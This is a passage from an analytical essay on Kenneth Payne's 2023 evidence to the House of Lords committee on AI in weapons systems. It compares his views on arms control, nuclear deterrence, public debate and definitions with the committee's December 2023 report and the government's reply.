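In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Payne called the idea "wholly unrealistic". He said people couldn't agree on what counts as AI research, and the security dilemma would stop anyone from pausing. He took the letter more seriously as a sign that people felt they had no say.

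His point about definitions is weak here, because the letter was about a small number of very large training runs, not AI research as a whole. His point about competition is stronger, since Elon Musk signed the letter the same month he incorporated a new AI company, xAI.

Browne suggested that policy would always lag behind the technology. Payne said he was "loath to agree", because academics would call that technological determinism, the belief that technology decides how societies develop regardless of their institutions and culture. But he also told the peers that technology had driven the move away from human control and was "inevitably coming down the track". Drone Wars UK's *The arms race towards autonomous weapons* called the panel's attitude fatalistic.

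Payne was also too quick to dismiss national regulation. He gave the example of Italy, which he thought had banned GPT-4, and said anyone could avoid the ban with a virtual private network. In fact, the Italian data protection authority had temporarily blocked ChatGPT. It lifted the block eight days after Payne spoke, once OpenAI had changed its privacy information and added age checks. People could get round the block, but it still led OpenAI to make those changes.

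### Could a treaty work?

Payne gave four reasons for doubting arms control, though he said he was "arguing against what I want to argue". Nobody agrees on what AI is. Developing it leaves few visible signs for inspectors to find. Much of it has both civilian and military uses. And states have a huge incentive to cheat if it gives them a large advantage.

Past treaties have avoided the problems of definition and dual use. In 1995 states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently. They didn't need to define or ban lasers in general, and armies still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly cover weapons that choose and attack targets without adequate human control. Payne asked whether regulators would have to include software that sorts military pensions, but such a treaty would not cover it.

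The small signature is harder to deal with. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons included no inspections, although a laboratory making vaccines can look much like one making weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret programme for years. Autonomous weapons could be even harder to check, because a software update could remove a drone's need for human approval overnight. Payne pointed out that outsiders can't easily tell what a drone's code permits.

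This makes the incentive to cheat his best argument. States have largely kept to the ban on blinding lasers, but few armies badly wanted them. Anti-personnel mines are more useful. Most states joined the 1997 treaty banning them, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025, Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the treaty because of the threat from Russia. Freedman, who was also pessimistic about arms control, had pointed to the mines being laid in Ukraine.

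States can ban a weapon even when compliance is hard to verify, but the ban may fail when a member feels threatened. Such a ban can still be useful, since most countries never built biological weapons and a treaty makes it harder to sell a weapon openly or boast about having it. Payne's argument casts more doubt on universal compliance than on a treaty's ability to reduce use.

Diplomacy has also gone further than he might have expected. Computer Weekly reported that the committee called for an effective international instrument. In 2025, 156 states backed a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, but it did not start treaty talks, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). The expert group's chair told a United Nations meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. By then more than 70 states (Stop Killer Robots, 2026) had said they were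 ready to negotiate from the group's draft text, and the next decision lay with a review conference in November. That forum works by consensus, so a single military power can block a treaty there.

### The arms race and British technology

Payne said "there is an arms race afoot". Some people avoid the term because they fear it will make an arms race worse, or because AI is a general technology like electricity. Drone Wars UK, which disagreed with the panel about much else, agreed with Payne that the competition was already an arms race. It used a definition that requires only apparently competitive increases in the quantity or quality of arms. A good deal of ordinary military modernisation would meet that definition.

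Payne said that more than two countries are in the AI arms race, and that China sees itself as behind the West. He worried that AI would shift the balance of power, which tends to make the world less stable. He thought the countries most at risk were those with large, old-fashioned armies, many of which buy British weapons. He also expected the gap between Britain and America to widen.

AI may not mainly help the countries that lead in it. In a Lords debate in June 2026, Baroness Helic described autonomous weapons as cheap, scalable and hard to contain (UK Defence Journal, *Autonomous weapons an Oppenheimer moment, peer warns*, 2026). If she is right, weaker states may gain a lot from them. More countries would then join the arms race Payne described, and a treaty would be harder to enforce, but his prediction that the leaders will pull further ahead would be less likely to hold.

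He wanted more computing power for Britain's university researchers, who had been leaving for private companies. He also suggested the country might need its own foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model that others can adapt), along with quantum computing and specialist AI for intelligence work, so that it wouldn't have to rely on foreign suppliers.

Four days later the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, with sovereign capability among its aims. The taskforce soon turned to safety and became what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests other developers' models. Britain has made more progress on Payne's request for computing power. Isambard-AI, a publicly owned supercomputer for researchers, opened fully in Bristol in 2025, though Britain still depends on the American company Nvidia for its most important part, the chips.

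### A second leg for the nuclear force

Payne recommended thinking about "re-establishing a second leg of the nuclear triad". A full triad consists of land-based missiles, submarines and aircraft. Britain has had only submarines since it retired its last air-dropped nuclear bombs in 1998.

He explained this in one sentence, but the reasoning is fairly simple. A missile submarine deters an attack because the enemy can't find it. An enemy that could track the one British submarine on patrol might be able to destroy every British nuclear weapon at sea. Payne had earlier mentioned shoals of underwater drones that could stay out indefinitely. Enough of them, with software to pick out a submarine's faint sounds, might make submarines easier to find. Nobody has shown that this can be done across an ocean, but a replacement for the submarines would take many years to build, so it makes sense to think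 about one early.

In June 2025 the government said it would buy 12 F-35A fighters and join NATO's nuclear mission, in which allied aircraft can carry American bombs. This gives Britain a second way to deliver nuclear weapons, but the bombs remain in American custody and only the US president can release them. If an enemy found the submarine on patrol and the president refused to release the bombs, the F-35As would be no use as a nuclear deterrent. They meet Payne's proposal for NATO's purposes, but not for an independent British force.

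The aircraft may not be much safer from new technology either. Earlier that month Ukraine had smuggled drones into Russia in lorries and destroyed bombers on their airfields. Ministers justified the purchase mainly by citing Britain's role in NATO and the threat from Russia, so there is little reason to think Payne's advice led to it.

### A public commission

Payne recommended a public commission like the one Ireland used to discuss abortion. He thought existing institutions weren't adequate for these debates. A commission was also his best answer to the determinism he disliked, because a society that debates a technology early has some chance of shaping it.

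The Irish Citizens' Assembly had 99 members and a Supreme Court judge as chair. A polling company recruited the members to match the population by age, sex, social class and region. They spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017, hearing from doctors, lawyers and campaigners on both sides and talking in small groups before a secret ballot. In that ballot, 64% voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reason. A parliamentary committee then examined their proposals, and in a referendum in May 2018 about 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban.

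Military AI would be a harder subject. The Irish members could hear nearly all the relevant evidence, but some of what a British panel needed would be officially secret. The Irish work also led to a referendum on a definite question, and it is hard to see an equivalent for drone swarms. But ordinary people could discuss how many mistakes they would accept from a machine, or whether it should ever choose a human target. Payne and Dear disagreed about such questions partly because they have no expert answer.

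No British government appears to have set up a commission of this kind. The 2025 Strategic Defence Review did call for a "national conversation" about defence, but mainly to explain the threats Britain faces and build support for meeting them.

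## Did the committee's report follow Payne's evidence?

*Proceed with Caution*, the committee's report of 1 December 2023, followed Payne's evidence only in part. The peers shared his concern about escalation and his wish for more public debate, but not his doubts about international agreement. Even where they agreed with him, their wording is usually closer to that of other witnesses. The government then rejected several of their main proposals, and its position on nuclear weapons was closer to Payne's than the committee's was.

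In the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee transcript for 20 April, Lisvane says he had spotted phrases that would be "strong competitors to appear in the eventual report", which gave the panel some reason to expect a mention. A quotation would show only that the peers liked the phrase. The committee's summary, UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), and the recommendations that the UK government reprinted in its reply leave out the report's footnotes, so they show where Payne and the peers agreed but not whether the report cites him.

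| Issue | Payne, April 2023 | Committee, December 2023 | Government, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | Keep people in control of a launch | Lead efforts to prohibit it | Keep human political control, with no ban |
| Human control of weapons | Hard to keep for swarms | Needed at every stage of a system's life | Accepted, but varying with context |
| Public debate | Set up a public commission | Engage the public and Parliament | Use existing channels |
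| Official definition | AI itself is hard to define | Adopt one without delay | Refused |
| International agreement | Slightly sceptical | Agree an instrument swiftly | Existing law is enough |
| Second nuclear leg | Think about one | Not among the main proposals | No reply needed |

### Escalation and nuclear command

The committee told the government not to use autonomous weapons "in a way that could result in unintended increases in escalatory risk". Payne would presumably have agreed, but for different reasons. He was worried about how machines judge an opponent's intentions, and about commanders who don't know how much the enemy has automated. The committee's summary lists shorter decision times, hacking, corrupted training data and people mistaking a statistical correlation for a fact, which are mostly problems of speed and reliability.

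The summary's warning that compressed decision time "may lead to increased tensions, miscommunication, and misunderstanding" fairly clearly comes from Charles Ovink, the UN disarmament official. According to the transcript, he told the committee on 30 March that AI might compress decision-making "and lead to increased tensions, miscommunication and misunderstanding", including between nuclear-armed states. Payne's public session came three weeks later, though he had already spoken to the peers once, probably in private.

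The peers also held a session on nuclear weapons on 15 June. According to the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee transcript, Christopher King, who headed the weapons of mass destruction branch in Ovink's office, spoke about poisoned data, hacked warning systems and shrinking decision times. James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, discussed many of the same problems. Between them, the three men raised most of the dangers in the summary.

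But neither King nor Johnson asked for the committee's eventual recommendation that Britain should lead efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems that warn, order and control nuclear forces. King's one recommendation was to work with other nuclear-armed states on reducing risk, including by keeping human control over launches. He thought an agreement on AI in NC3 would be worth having even if it wasn't legally binding. Johnson suggested banning both AI that launches nuclear weapons by itself and attacks on command systems. He also passed on the argument that AI could help to make sense of a missile warning, since an American president might have only 15 minutes to respond to a launch from a submarine.

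Banning AI would have different practical effects from keeping human control. If software at an early-warning station indicated with 94% confidence that missiles were heading for Britain, the prime minister would still decide what to do, so a human would formally remain in control. The committee's ban would remove the software, which would prevent a prime minister from acting on its false alarms. But a complete ban could also remove AI that protects the nuclear network from hackers. Lisvane listed that protection among AI's possible benefits when the Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024, according to Parallel Parliament.

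The government promised human political control of British nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which leaves room for some AI. It said it was encouraging other nuclear-armed states to make the same promise. Payne had also treated the launch decision as the point where human control mattered, and he had not proposed a ban on AI elsewhere in the system. Lisvane told the Lords that the government should at least lead international efforts towards a prohibition, but there is still no treaty that keeps AI out of nuclear command, control and communications.

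### Human control

The committee wanted the government to build human control into every stage of a weapon's life, from design to deployment, and especially into the selection and attack of targets. Payne had said that nobody could control every decision by every drone in a swarm. The two positions can be compatible, because designers and commanders can restrict a swarm before launch. But Payne expected human control to be weakest when a system selects and attacks targets, and the committee didn't explain in its recommendation how to maintain control at that point.

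The committee concluded that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines." This wording probably came from the United Nations. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons, in which Britain takes part, agreed on almost the same words in 2019 and said that states should consider human responsibility across a weapon's entire life cycle. King reminded the peers of this in June.

Other witnesses made similar arguments. Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions, Lords told* reports that legal and software experts told the committee AI could not make sense of the complicated context of combat. Freedman also wanted people to decide what to attack. Houghton already agreed. In the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee transcript for 11 May, he tells Freedman that a commander can't delegate legal or moral responsibility to a machine, though he can permit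 it to act automatically. A year later he told the Lords that the need to preserve human agency was perhaps the committee's most important finding.

The government could easily accept all this because its policy already required "context-appropriate human involvement". It expected a weapon to need more autonomy at sea or in high-speed air defence than in a crowded city. Black had drawn much the same contrast on 20 April, between a ship facing a missile and a megacity full of civilians. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published the internal rules it had promised, a directive called *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*.

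Nobody had settled how much human control is enough. In the 2024 debate, Baroness Hodgson cited reports that Israel's Lavender system had suggested targets in Gaza and that officers had spent 20 seconds considering each one. The Bishop of Newcastle mentioned a database of 37,000 potential targets, which one officer could approve in about 206 hours at that rate. The Israeli military disputed the reports, but if they are right, a person approved every target and still had very little control.

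### The rest of Payne's panel

The recommendations reflect Dear's evidence more clearly than anything else from the 20 April session. The committee said the government must show its commitment to "deterrence by denial" to protect citizens from autonomous weapons in the hands of non-state groups. Dear had used that phrase when discussing the same problem, and had explained that defenders could jam cheap drones, damage their circuits or stop them with a net. The term is common in strategic studies, so the committee could have taken it from elsewhere. Dear had also warned the peers not to overstate the threat.

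The committee recommended training operators to know a system's limits well enough to override it. This recommendation plausibly drew more on Bowman than on Payne, who had mentioned training as a remedy for automation bias but went into less detail about what operators need to understand. The government agreed, adding only that operators wouldn't need a software engineer's knowledge.

The committee went against Payne on auditing data. Sarfraz had asked whether anyone should audit the data used to train weapons. Payne was sceptical, because people don't agree on what makes data fair. He also pointed out that armies look for ways to surprise each other, so nobody can know in advance what data a weapon will need. Dear was more hopeful and named several software tools that check data for bias. The committee recommended continuous audits and independent certification "as appropriate".

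Payne was right that no audit can prove a dataset complete, but an audit can still find obvious gaps. If engineers have trained a system only on tanks in open desert, an auditor can warn a commander not to use it in a town.

Payne may have agreed more with the committee about pay. The peers found that the ministry offered around half what private companies did, and called for new pay scales or secondments. Payne had complained about the salary for the AI ethics post in 2022, though to a different Lords committee. Many other people had noticed the same problem, so this overlap is weak evidence that he influenced the report. The government said it couldn't compete directly on pay, but would look at more flexible allowances and appoint someone to lead on AI skills.

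Payne's proposal for a second way to deliver nuclear weapons is not among the committee's four main proposals, and its nuclear recommendation deals only with NC3. This is unsurprising, because the peers were studying AI in weapons, and whether Britain should also carry nuclear bombs on aircraft is a much larger question about defence policy and money.

### Public debate

Payne wanted a democratically selected commission to discuss military AI. The committee shared his aim but proposed a different method. UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI* said ministers must "seek, establish and retain public confidence and democratic endorsement" by improving public understanding and giving Parliament a larger role.

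These ideas give the public different roles. Members of a commission like Ireland's could hear the evidence and conclude that Britain shouldn't build a certain weapon. "Endorsement" suggests that ministers choose a policy and then persuade people to support it. Airforce Technology read the report this way, saying it recommended that the government seek public support for wider use of autonomous weapons. But the committee also wanted Parliament to scrutinise policy and said ministers must not use secrecy to avoid accountability.

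Browne may have been at least as responsible as Payne for the emphasis on the public. In the April session, before Payne made his recommendation, Browne had asked where the public was being consulted and whether this would happen only in retrospect. Browne, a former defence secretary, said he knew what it was like to hear from parents who thought different technology would have saved their son.

The government said, discouragingly, that defence did not commonly engage "with the public at large", for example through consultations or polling. It pointed instead to its ethics advisory panel, public events and contacts with universities and campaign groups. These may produce useful advice, but they mostly reach people who already follow the subject.

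The committee had little more success when it asked for annual figures on military AI spending so that outsiders could judge whether the amount was sensible. The government replied that AI is usually one component of a larger system, and compared the task to putting a price on the AI in a smartphone. Lord Stevens of Birmingham, who was not on the committee, agreed that AI spending would be impossible to separate out.

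Lord Mitchell, a member of the committee, had pushed for a formal mechanism to keep the report up to date. He told the Lords that the government had ignored this and called its reply "tepid and, on occasion, wrong". A later UK Parliament report on AI in defence described the Lords' work as comprehensive and avoided duplicating it, concentrating on Britain's ability to develop and deploy AI. Payne had warned the committee about debates that stick to the technology of the day, but its report was left with no regular way to be updated as the technology changed.

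### A definition

The committee recommended two official definitions. A fully autonomous system could, once activated, identify, select and attack targets with lethal force "without further intervention by an operator". A partially autonomous one would have some decision-making autonomy in functions such as identifying or intercepting a target. The first definition closely follows wording the US Defense Department has used since 2012.

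Payne had doubted that anyone could agree on what AI is, but this definition hardly depends on such agreement. It describes what a weapon can do, so it would apply whether the weapon's software was a neural network or a few simple rules.

Other witnesses objected more directly. King advised against a rigid national definition because it might later make it harder for Britain to join an international agreement. Noam Lubell, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, preferred general rules that would apply to any system, however people defined it. On the other side, Browne cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thought the vagueness was harming cooperation between governments, and the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo, who feared that unscrupulous states could build autonomous weapons without ever calling them that. The peers seem to have found Russell and Taddeo more convincing.

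The government refused to adopt a definition, and its reason was nearly the opposite of King's. It feared that campaigners would use one as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons, though it accepted that the committee didn't intend this. It also objected that the definition covers what a system could do, regardless of the limits people place on it. A ban based on the definition might cover Phalanx, for example, even when its crew had set it to manual.

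That objection is weaker against a definition than it would be against a badly written ban. The United States has had a definition for more than a decade, and this has not stopped it from developing autonomous weapons. Browne compared making policy without a definition to making a suit for a man whose measurements are secret. Earl Attlee was happier with the government's position, because a definition might leave out something nobody had foreseen. Labour, which replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, doesn't appear to have adopted a definition either.

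### An international instrument

Payne and the committee disagreed most clearly about international regulation. He was "slightly sceptical" about its prospects. The committee called for "swift agreement of an effective international instrument" and said this should prohibit systems that can't comply with international humanitarian law.

The report left open whether the instrument should be a binding treaty or a non-binding statement of how existing law applies. This slightly narrows its disagreement with Payne. States could agree on a statement without inspecting each other's software, so his point about verification would matter less. But a non-binding statement would also do less than a treaty to restrain a state that badly wanted the weapons, which was his main worry.

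Freedman shared Payne's doubts and had told the peers that countries would have to restrain themselves and hope others were thinking in similar ways. The committee made an international agreement one of its four main proposals, even though both professors, who were from the same university, had advised it not to expect much. Pressure for an agreement was growing outside Parliament. In October 2023, two months before the report came out, the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly urged states to negotiate a treaty by 2026.

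Hamilton, a member of the committee, also sided with Payne. He had signed the report, but told the Lords that he was "absolutely certain that nothing whatever is going to happen on this front". Attlee gave a more specific reason for pessimism, which is a concrete version of Payne's argument about the incentive to cheat. In Ukraine, each side jams the radio links between the other's drones and their operators. A drone that can choose its own target doesn't need the link, so a country fighting for survival would have to use such drones unless a treaty stopped it, and he thought such a treaty would be hard to negotiate.

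In its written reply, the government declined to commit to a new instrument, saying that IHL already provided an effective framework and that the UN expert group was the best place for further talks. This conclusion was close to Payne's, but he would not have fully accepted the reasoning. He doubted that states would keep to a new agreement, but he had also told the peers that testing a machine against IHL was not sufficient, because the law contains tensions that nobody knows how to program.

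The government pointed out that Britain had co-sponsored draft articles on autonomous weapons in March 2023 and joined 51 other states in a statement in May. It had also agreed to a new mandate for the expert group, which was to draw up elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Under that wording, Britain could take part without accepting that the result should be a treaty. But Lisvane said a country that wanted to promote responsible AI had to press for early agreement, and that the reports from Gaza showed how urgent it was.

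Britain didn't block the final report that the expert group adopted under that mandate in September 2026, but a state can accept a report and still oppose a binding treaty. The Labour government's aims for the next stage are less clear. The UK Defence Journal reported that Baroness Helic was still pressing ministers in June 2026 on what they were doing to build international controls. By then, two and a half years after the committee reported, states had not reached the swift agreement it wanted.
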